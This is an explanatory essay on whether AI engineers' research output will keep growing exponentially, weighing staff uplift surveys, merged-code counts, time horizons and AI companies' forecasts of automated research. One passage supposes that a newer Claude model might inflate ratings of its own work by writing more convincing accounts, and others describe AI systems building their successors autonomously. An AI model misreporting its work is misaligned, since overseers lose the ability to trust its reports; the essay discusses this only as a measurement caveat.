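# Will research output per AI engineer keep growing exponentially?

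## What would exponential growth in research output per engineer mean?

Research output per engineer is the useful research or engineering work that one person at an AI company completes in a given time, using whatever tools and computing power they have. During 2025 and 2026, engineers and researchers at AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI handed much of their programming to AI systems, and each person's output of code and experiments rose steeply. Some forecasters expect output per person to keep multiplying as the models improve. Whether it does matters more than most questions about office productivity, because these engineers and researchers build the next generation of models, and better models could raise their output again.

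When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated completing four times as much work as they would without AI. If that multiple doubled every six months, an engineer who started at four would do the work of 16 unaided engineers after one year, 64 after two and 256 after three. The difficulty is in defining the work that is being multiplied.

### How people build a frontier model

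*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides research on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their day, into stages. Researchers propose ideas and decide which to try first. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run the experiments, sometimes across many machines that they must monitor for failures, and analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. A company repeats these stages many times on trial versions before it commits to a final training run, the long and expensive computation that produces the model it will release. Along the way, staff evaluate the trial versions on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and check them for dangerous behaviour.

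Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the work of AI development between engineers and researchers. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. The ability to choose well is called research judgment, or research taste. Many people do some of both jobs, and "output per engineer" usually covers both.

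The recent change comes from agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by writing and running code and using other tools. An engineer with agents uses two kinds of computing power. Inference compute runs trained models, including the agents. Experimental compute is used for trial training runs and tests, but not for the final training of a released model. OpenAI is the only case with a public estimate of how much compute goes to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 90% of the company's research compute in 2024, with the other 10% going to final training runs. An engineer whose agents write code ten times faster still needs enough compute to run it.

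### Activity, finished work, useful output and progress

Suppose a researcher asks her agents to test twelve ways of filtering training data. By evening they have written 6,000 lines of code and started forty training runs, all of which counts as activity. Nine of the twelve tests produce clean results that a colleague could rely on, and these are finished work. Seven of them confirm what the team already believed. Another rules out a plan that would have taken a month, and the last identifies a filter that lets a model learn the same skills with less computation. Those last two results are the useful research output. The pace of AI progress is a separate measure of whether the company's models now improve faster than before, which depends on much besides this researcher's work.

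Activity can grow without more work being finished, because agents may write more code to do the same job and because somebody has to check that code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, points to a randomised trial from early 2025. Ten developers in the trial wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, a step that limits total output however fast the other steps become.

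The amount of finished work can also grow faster than its value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. This takes far less time than building it by hand, but the dashboard matters little to the project and she would never have built it without AI. According to an earlier METR (2026) analysis of transcripts from coding agents, people also use AI for the tasks where they expect it to help, so the time saved on those tasks overstates the gain across a whole working day.

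A measure of speed can also understate output, because it misses valuable work that nobody could have attempted before. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do the same. No company would have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes should count as less than four years of research output, but more than none.

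The step from useful output to faster progress is the least certain one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several frictions: limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, training runs that take a long time whoever designs them, and diminishing returns. In many fields, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken more research labour as the easy discoveries run out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm really improved a model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that more automation may even be needed just to keep progress at its present speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports more code and more experiments per researcher, but warns that overall progress probably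 won't keep pace with those counts. Progress can also speed up without any change in output per person, if a company hires more people or buys more chips.

A calculation by Kwa puts rough numbers on the chain. He starts from Anthropic's report that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so he treats output as a product of code and everything else, each raised to the power of its share of working time before AI. If code output rises by a factor M, coding took a share β of the time, and nothing else speeds up, then a researcher's total output rises by

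U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. The speed of a company's research depends on computing power as well as labour, and Kwa borrows a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55. This exponent is an elasticity, meaning that a 1% increase in labour raises research speed by about 0.55% if computing power stays fixed. Raising 2.8 to the power 0.55 gives about 1.8. The same staff in the same month could therefore produce eight times as much code, be 2.8 times as productive overall, and make the company's research 1.8 times as fast. These values are only rough estimates. Kwa assumes that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as an old one and that AI doesn't help with the non-coding half of the job, and these assumptions push the answer in opposite directions. He also notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

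Two measures of AI progress are in wide use. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. Anthropic quotes a time horizon of about four minutes for its best model of March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on it than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025.

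Companies do not always separate these measures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) lists lines of code changed, experiments, and OpenAI's own version of the ECI under the heading "Outputs". Lines of code and the ECI, which measures model ability, are at opposite ends of the chain, and a rise in one is weak evidence of a rise in the other.

### Uplift and growth since an earlier year

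The fourfold figure for the engineer at the start is an uplift, which is her output with AI divided by what she would produce now without it. The growth in her output since 2024 is a different ratio. Suppose chatbots already gave her an uplift of 1.25x in 2024. If nothing else changed, a fourfold uplift in 2026 means her output grew 3.2-fold over the two years. If better internal software and more computing power per person would have raised her output by half even without AI, it grew 4.8-fold.

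Hiring also makes averages harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at Anthropic and OpenAI doubled or tripled each year from 2022 to 2024. If growth continued at close to that rate, most of the people included in a 2026 average were not in the 2024 one. These newer employees may be better or worse at the job, or may do different work.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports two figures from an investigation of Anthropic's research that METR published in November 2026. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The first figure compares staff's productivity with what it would be without AI, while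 the second compares the rate of progress with an earlier rate, from a period when staff already had AI help, so the gap between them doesn't show that most of the extra output was wasted.

Measuring a faster pace of progress also doesn't establish what caused it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that is met only if the pace of progress doubles and the doubling is plausibly due to the automation of research rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs.

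Output per engineer differs from what economists call "research productivity", which is the rate of progress per unit of research effort, counting all the people and machines at work as effort. Cunningham and colleagues, in a deliberately rough calibration, assume that algorithmic efficiency (how little training compute it takes to reach a given capability) triples every year, and that total research effort also triples. If effort must triple each year to keep the growth rate constant, research productivity in the economists' sense falls by two-thirds a year, even though every engineer could be getting more done.

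### Shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same factor in every equal period, so its doubling time stays constant. Growth is slower than exponential when the doubling time lengthens, even if the quantity keeps rising forever. Growth saturates when it slows because the quantity is nearing a ceiling. Here, growth accelerates when the doubling time shortens. The table uses invented numbers to apply each pattern to an engineer who starts at four times her unaided output.

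| Pattern | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential (adds 4 each half-year) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Saturation (ceiling of 12) | 4 | 8 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 11.9 |
| Exponential (doubles each half-year) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Acceleration (multiplies by 2, then 3, 4 and 5) | 4 | 8 | 24 | 96 | 480 |

All four rows are the same for the first six months. After a year, an engineer whose output grows exponentially is at 16 and one whose output grows linearly is at 12, a gap that a staff poll could easily miss. After two years, the gap is obvious. Anthropic concedes that its own exponential curves may turn out to be S-curves, which look exponential early on and then flatten, though it considers this unlikely.

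Cunningham and colleagues work out when growth in algorithmic efficiency would fade, stay exponential or accelerate if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stood still. Better algorithms make more capable models, which help to find further improvements, but improvements also get harder to find. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by less than 1%, growth fades. If it raises the flow by more than 1%, growth accelerates without any increase in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Exponential growth needs exactly 1%, which would be a coincidence. In practice, companies have added people and chips every year, and these growing inputs can keep growth exponential when it would otherwise slow. A few years of exponential growth are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if companies stopped hiring and buying chips.

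Whether growth is exponential also depends on the units. Doubling is meaningful for lines of code and time horizons, where zero means none. The ECI has no such zero, so a score twice as high does not mean a model is twice as capable. Cunningham and colleagues take the exponential of the score before calculating percentage changes, which turns a steady gain in points into exponential growth.

Even if the count is accurate and growth is truly exponential, the estimated doubling time depends on the start date chosen. The eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 is three doublings. If growth began at the start of January 2025, those doublings took 16.5 months to the middle of that quarter, or 5.5 months each. Measured from the middle of 2024, they took 22.5 months, or 7.5 months each. Over two more years, a doubling time of 5.5 months would give a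 further 21-fold increase, while 7.5 months would give about a ninefold one.

January 2025 is the better starting point for describing the growth, since Anthropic reports that code per engineer was flat through 2024. But one can pick that date only after seeing the curve, and a single rate measured from it still doesn't show that the growth was uneven. By Kwa's quarterly values, output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The first increase implies a doubling time of about two and a half months, and the second about six and a half.

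## Who forecasts continued growth, and how do they derive it?

Most forecasters of an engineer's output start from how fast AI models improve, then estimate how much a better model adds to the work of the people who use it. Few rely on the simplest method, which is to extend the curve of merged code. Anthropic and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, make claims about how much a person can get done. OpenAI and others predict when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or how fast AI will progress, and those predictions could come true at very different levels of output per person.

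### Forecasts of what a person can do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, either because more data and computing power can't produce good research judgment or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development, while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors, and the pace of progress depends largely on the supply of computing power.

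Anthropic expects the second future and thinks a stall is unlikely, mainly because every ability it can measure has followed the same upward curve, with no sign yet of slowing. This includes abilities that are hard to measure, such as writing high-quality code. Anthropic also argues that AI research seldom depends on rare breakthroughs, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is already good at. However, growth that later levels off could look the same at this stage, so the lack of a slowdown so far is better evidence about the next few months than about the next few years.

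A company of 100 that does the work of 10,000 has an uplift of 100x, and one that does the work of 100,000 has an uplift of 1,000x. Anthropic gives no date for either. The uplift in its March 2026 poll was 4x, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. Starting from 4x, it would take 4.6 doublings to reach 100x and 8 to reach 1,000x. If uplift doubled every six months, Anthropic would reach 100x in mid-2028 and 1,000x in spring 2030.

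Anthropic also argues that growth would continue even if Claude never acquired good research judgment. People would spend their time setting direction, which Anthropic puts at a single-digit percentage of the work, while Claude did the rest, and the result would be "compounding acceleration". The arithmetic supports only a limited gain. If setting direction took 5% of a researcher's time before AI, and AI made the other 95% instant, she could do 20 times as much, and further improvement in that 95% would not help her. Anthropic cites this limit, known as Amdahl's law, as a caution about its second future. Unless AI also speeds up setting direction, a 100x gain is possible only if that work originally took no more than 1% of her time, and a 1,000x gain only if it took no more than 0.1%.

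The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. This covers only one part of a researcher's job. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are that coding uplift is 2x and that the amount above 1x doubles every five months. He expects uplift to be about 20x when an "Automated Coder" arrives, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

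### Forecasts of AI abilities and faster progress

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. The target doesn't include a figure for output per person. Such a system might remove the limit that human direction places on Anthropic's second future, but it would make output per person harder to interpret. If AI did nearly all the research and half the staff left, output per remaining person would almost double without any increase in research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), progress could slow as tasks that are hard to automate take up more of researchers' time, and computing power could become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks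 ease.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar prediction. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) he sees a greater than 60% chance that an AI model will be able to build a better version of itself, completely autonomously, by the end of 2028. His forecast is about whether people are needed at all, and it doesn't depend on how much each of them produces in the meantime.

Other forecasts concern the speed of AI progress. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events of all kinds, estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

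The study measured progress in effective compute, the factor by which a company using only older methods would have to increase its computing power to match a newer model. A company that doubles both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods raises effective compute fourfold. The tripling would count as having happened if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

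These low probabilities don't rule out rapid growth in output per person, which can happen without any speed-up in progress. When the participants assumed that AI beat human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. METR treats all of these numbers as only suggestive, because the sample was small and answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The forecasts also predate the steep rise in code output of late 2025 and 2026.

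*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, forecasts a "progress multiplier", the speed at which AI methods improve with AI's help divided by the speed without it, when computing power is not growing much in either case. It assumes that a superhuman coder, which is faster and cheaper than the best human programmer, would speed up the writing of code about 100-fold but progress only 5-fold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. The multiplier rises to 25 for an AI that matches the best human researchers while working faster, to 250 for one that is vastly better than them, and to 2,000 for one that far exceeds people at every cognitive task.

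### From better models to more output

Anthropic argues in words that steady gains in ability will keep multiplying what people can do. Two published estimates make it possible to put numbers on the argument. The AI Futures Project takes the best models' score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to be rising by 15 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from the uplift that engineers report, that each point has added about 9% to the productivity of AI research since the launch of coding agents. The inference then has three steps:

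1. The ability of the best models rises by a constant number of points a year.
2. Each point raises a person's output by the same percentage.
3. Output therefore grows exponentially.

If ability rises by p points a year and each point adds a fraction r to output, then

yearly growth factor = (1 + r)^p

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / (p × ln(1 + r))

With p = 15 and r = 0.09, output grows about 3.6-fold a year and doubles every 6.4 months. A researcher who now finishes one project a month would finish about 3.6 a month after one year and 13 after two. The next table shows how growth changes if either p or r is lower.

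| ECI points a year | Gain in output per point | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9% | 3.6x | 13x | 6.4 months |
| 10 | 9% | 2.4x | 5.6x | 9.7 months |
| 7.5 | 9% | 1.9x | 3.6x | 12.9 months |
| 15 | 6% | 2.4x | 5.7x | 9.5 months |
| 15 | 4.5% | 1.9x | 3.7x | 12.6 months |
| 7.5 | 4.5% | 1.4x | 1.9x | 25.2 months |

Halving either number roughly doubles the doubling time and cuts two-year growth from 13-fold to less than fourfold. Published estimates of the first number are close. According to a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI finds 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index, compared with Epoch AI's 14. Those rates give doubling times of 5.9 and 6.9 months. The 9% is much less certain because it relies on engineers'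 reports of their own productivity.

The first step of the argument depends on companies continuing to multiply their computing power. In the AI Futures model, the score rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and by another fixed number each year through better software, so without that growth in compute the score would rise more slowly than it does now.

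The second step is weaker, because nobody has shown that each new point should add the same percentage as the last. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising lately, in which case output would grow faster than exponentially. The gain could also fall, if researchers run short of something that better models don't supply. If it were 9% in the first year, 6% in the second and 4% in the third, output would still grow about 16-fold over the three years, but the yearly factor would shrink from 3.6 to 2.4 to 1.8. At a constant 9%, output would grow 48-fold.

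This growth does not require self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs. The calculation takes the 15 points a year as given, and companies may be gaining them largely by buying chips and hiring people. An engineer's output would grow 3.6-fold a year even if her work did nothing to improve the next model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that self-sustaining acceleration would require each point to raise research productivity by at least 15%, well above the 9% so far.

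### The AI Futures formula

The AI Futures Project assumes that only the excess over one doubles at a fixed rate. This excess is the extra output that AI provides, as a share of what the person would produce without it. If uplift is now U₀ and the excess doubles every D months, then after t months uplift is

U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/D)

The table starts from an uplift of 1.1x and uses Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months.

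| Month | Excess | Uplift | Rise in uplift since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.1x | – |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.2x | 9% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.4x | 17% |
| 15 | 0.8 | 1.8x | 29% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 2.6x | 44% |
| 25 | 3.2 | 4.2x | 62% |

The excess, which is uplift minus one, has doubled every five months. Uplift has therefore grown faster over time, by 9% in the first five months and 62% in the last five. Someone looking only at uplift might attribute this acceleration to a breakthrough around month 15. Once uplift is large, subtracting one makes little difference, so uplift also doubles about every five months.

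Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4x with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. The excess over 1x thus grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But Mythos Preview was more capable than expected from the long-term trend in Anthropic's models. The forecasters therefore replaced its actual date with the date when the trend would have reached the same ability, which lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to five, partly in deference to colleagues who felt that growth had been slower.

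The two surveys are not directly comparable, because the 1.25x is a median for a group chosen for heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the 4x is a geometric mean from a broader poll that asked about output in general. Staff probably also overestimate their uplift, but this would distort the doubling time only if the factor by which they overstate the excess over 1x changed between surveys. If that factor was two both times, the true uplifts were 1.125x and 2.5x, and the excess still rose twelvefold.

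Exaggerating the starting level matters far more. Kokotajlo settled on 2x after weighing Anthropic's 4x against lower figures, including Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. If coding uplift is 2x in August 2026, it would take 21 months to reach 20x, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. The date would be September 2027 starting from 4x, and spring 2030 starting from 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value.

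In the group's full model, the doubling time of the excess shortens as AI automates a larger share of coding tasks, and the result also depends on the growth of computing power and human labour. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, suggests that AI systems could limit uplift if the reliability of their reasoning and their alignment with what people want improve more slowly than their technical skill.

Even if coding uplift grows as predicted, output per researcher may not. Kwa gives a more general version of his formula for turning one into the other:

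U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is again coding's share of working time before AI, g is the coding uplift, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other parts of the job. Kwa doesn't know the right value of σ for AI research, so he tries a range. If coding took half the time and coding uplift reaches 20x, the researcher's total output rises 10.5-fold with σ = 2, where code substitutes well for other work. With σ = 1, which gives Kwa's simpler formula, it rises 4.5-fold. With σ = 0.5, where extra code is of little use without more of everything else, it rises only 2.7-fold, and it would level off below fourfold even if coding uplift kept doubling indefinitely.

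### Longer tasks as a forecasting input

The AI Futures Project based its forecasts on METR's time horizons before it used uplift. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) starts by extending the exponential trend in the length of coding tasks that models can complete. The forecasters guess what length would correspond to an Automated Coder and read off the date when the trend reaches it. They then adjust for growth in computing power and staff, which could slow and so slow the trend, and for AI speeding up AI research, which would accelerate it. They also expect that, at some point, each doubling will take less time than the last, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon.

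The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Anthropic quotes about four months, down from seven on the earlier trend. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives roughly 3.5 months for 2025. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours, two years of growth would bring the horizon to about three working weeks if it doubled every seven months, 19 weeks if it doubled every four, and 35 weeks at the Redwood rate. The correct rate is also getting harder to determine, because models are approaching the limit of what METR's existing tasks can measure. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which is near that limit.

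A longer time horizon lets an engineer hand over bigger tasks to an agent, but her output needn't rise in proportion. For example, suppose a project would take her 160 hours by hand, each handover takes her 15 minutes, and checking a result takes a tenth of the time she would have needed to do the task herself. With four-hour tasks, she makes 40 handovers and spends 26 hours in total, so she works about six times as fast as she would by hand. With 32-hour tasks, she makes five handovers and spends a little over 17 hours, which is about nine times as fast. The horizon is eight times as long, but her output rises by only about half because checking still takes 16 hours. The example also assumes that every task succeeds, whereas the usual time horizon is the task length at which half of them fail.

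The record so far fits this pattern. Anthropic's figures for its own models imply that the time horizon grew 180-fold between March 2024 and early 2026, while its engineers' merged code grew eightfold over roughly the same period. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said it was relying less on time horizons because nobody knows what horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would, and because forecasters disagree strongly about how much the trend will steepen. It gave the most weight to uplift and added a third method based on AI companies' revenue.

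All three methods produced similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. Their dates also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

In their 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027, the date in *AI 2027*. By December 2025, the AI Futures Project had pushed back its median forecast for full coding automation by three to five years, mainly because it had assumed too much acceleration from AI before that point in its earlier model. The group said that improvements to its modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

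In August 2026 the group compared *AI 2027* with events and judged that the world was moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Uplift lagged well behind the other measures, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The comparison is a weak test of uplift forecasting because the group graded its prediction against its own later estimates.

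In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced a nearer deadline of September 2026 for an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It declared that it had met the goal on time, by its own measurements. Kahn reports that people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

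## What do the AI laboratories' own records show?

AI companies have published a small number of internal records since mid-2026, including the measurements behind OpenAI's declaration. Most of these records are counts of activity, such as lines of code, experiments or hours of agent running time. The counts rise steeply, but their units and starting dates differ, and the companies calculate per-person figures in different ways.

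### Code per engineer at Anthropic

Anthropic counts the lines of code that each engineer merges into its shared codebase per day. The count excludes abandoned drafts and scripts that someone runs once and deletes. The quarterly figures, which run from spring 2021 to spring 2026, were flat until the end of 2024. They rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Anthropic reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

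The introduction to the same article gives a different baseline, with engineers now shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did "from 2021-2025". The two statements can't both be exactly right, because output was already rising in 2025. If engineers merged one unit a day through 2024 and averaged 1.7 in 2025, the five-year average would be 1.14, and eight times that would be 9.1 times the 2024 level. The discrepancy is small, and 2024 is the better baseline because it is the one given in the description of the chart.

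The introduction also refers to engineers "on average", while the later passage describes the typical engineer. The two figures could be very different. If nine engineers each merge 400 lines a day and a tenth engineer merges 4,400, the average is 800, twice what each of the nine merges.

Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. It also says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, which removes one motive for padding, but agents may still write more lines than a person would for the same job. Many Anthropic staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. If they are right, the line count overstated the gain more in 2025 than later.

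Code has multiplied outside AI companies too. Anthropic cites figures from GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is developed, of about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, or roughly 14 billion a year. These are totals for all users, not output per person, but they suggest that code output surges wherever people adopt coding agents, whether or not they are doing research.

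### The share of code that AI writes

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before the company released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative because Anthropic's attribution method misses some of the lines Claude wrote. The remainder also includes code that ordinary software generated automatically, so people did not write all of it.

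If Claude's share of code was 3% in February 2025, it doubled about every three months to reach 80% in May 2026. It can't double again because a share can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off even if the amount of code keeps doubling.

The connection between the share and the amount of code depends on how much people still write themselves. If s is AI's share and h is the amount that people write, relative to what they wrote before AI, then the total amount of code relative to before is

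T = h / (1 − s)

| AI's share of code | Total code if people write as much as before | Total code if people write a fifth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5x | 1x |
| 90% | 10x | 2x |
| 95% | 20x | 4x |
| 97.5% | 40x | 8x |

In each column, the total doubles from one row to the next, while the share rises by less each time. If a company's code were growing exponentially, the share alone would make it look as if that growth had almost stopped.

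We can infer little about uplift from the 80% share in the first row, because companies with the same share can have very different uplifts. Suppose that engineers at one company used to write 100 lines of code a day. They now write 20 and their agents write 80, but they spend the time they save on instructing the agents and correcting their mistakes. They finish the same work as before, so their uplift is about 1x. Engineers at a second company still write 100 lines a day, and their agents add 400, which is also 80% of the total. If the new lines are as useful as the old ones, and coding used to take half of the working day, Kwa's simpler formula gives an uplift of 2.2x.

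Anthropic publishes both Claude's share of merged code and the growth in code merged per engineer, but these figures don't show how much time engineers still spend writing code. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, and up to 20% of it isn't attributable to Claude, that remainder could be as much as 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Taken literally, this means people at Anthropic might be writing more code by hand than ever. That is hard to reconcile with one employee's remark to colleagues that they hadn't written any code for about five months. Automatically generated code and gaps in attribution probably account for much of the remainder, but the published figures don't separate these from handwritten code.

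### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades the company's AI research and development work, including programming, by how much of it Claude can take on. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), this means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, and none of the tasks in the index ran with full autonomy. The share Claude led in February was under 1%, according to Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development.

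Counting only the work above a threshold can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task qualifies once Claude can do 80% of its steps. If Claude could do 75% of the steps in a large group of tasks in February and 85% in August, the whole group would enter the index at once, although Claude's contribution had grown only slightly. Large improvements can also go uncounted, because work that Claude speeds up threefold but does not lead adds nothing to the 26%.

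The index also doesn't translate directly into output per person. If the 26% of work Claude leads took no human time, and the other 74% took as long as before, each person could do about 1.35 times as much (1/0.74). Supervising Claude takes time, which would lower that figure, but Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead, which would raise it.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. If the rater was equally lenient in both months, both figures would be too high, but the growth between them might not be affected. It would be a bigger problem if the rater became more lenient, perhaps because a newer Claude wrote more convincing accounts of its work. Still, rater error would have to be very large to explain the whole rise. Even if the August figure was double the true one, Claude would have been leading 13% of the work, up from less than 1% six months earlier.

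### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, in mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The research organisation includes managers and people who build infrastructure, and OpenAI's tracking covers most but not all agent use.

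The 3.1 figure measures how long agents ran, not how much work they did. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it into 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, spread across agents working in parallel, including subagents started by other agents. The amount of work done in an hour of running time varies. In one case at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours, or a quarter of an agent-workday, to do what would normally take a person two or three days. In another case, Claude agents spent 800 hours, or 100 agent-workdays, on a research problem that two people had worked on for about a week. The agents got much further, but they ran for about ten times as long as the two people had worked in total.

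A researcher might run four agents for six hours each, a total of three agent-workdays. One fixes a bug that would have taken her four hours. Two try different versions of a change, and she keeps one, which would also have taken her four hours. The fourth monitors a training run, which saves her no time because nobody would otherwise have monitored it. She spends two hours of her eight-hour day instructing the agents and checking their work, and the other six on her own tasks. In total, she gets 14 hours' worth of work done instead of eight, an uplift of 1.75x.

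Agent-hours can even fall as agents improve, because a new model may fix the same bug in half the time.

The November 2026 report gives a figure of 5.7 agent-workdays for October. According to Infobae, this is per researcher per calendar day, including weekends, and is 11 times the figure for May. The September report's figure, for August, was per workday of human labour. If researchers work five days in seven, multiplying the May and October figures by 7/5 makes them comparable with the August one.

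| 2026 | Agent-workdays as OpenAI reported them | Agent-workdays per human workday |
|---|---|---|
| May | about 0.5 per researcher per calendar day | 0.7 |
| Mid-August | 3.1 per human workday | 3.1 |
| October | 5.7 per researcher per calendar day | 8.0 |

With a common denominator, agent time doubled about every month and a half, both between May and August and afterward. Read as one series, the reported numbers would instead show a sharp slowdown, from doubling every 1.2 months to every 2.3. The conversion is rough, since it ignores holidays and assumes that OpenAI tracked the same tools throughout. If researchers work six days a week, the October figure is 6.7, and the doubling time lengthens from 1.3 months to 1.8. Growth may therefore have slowed somewhat, but much less than it appears to in the reported numbers.

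By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once and over 10% ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. In its September report, OpenAI based this count on each researcher's daily peak and included subagents, so a researcher whose one agent briefly called on three helpers would count as running four. Many of the peaks must be short. An agent that runs day and night supplies three agent-workdays per calendar day, so the average of 5.7 agent-workdays is equivalent to 1.9 agents running continuously. If two-thirds of researchers kept four agents running around the clock, that average would be at least 2.7 agents.

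### Code and experiments at OpenAI

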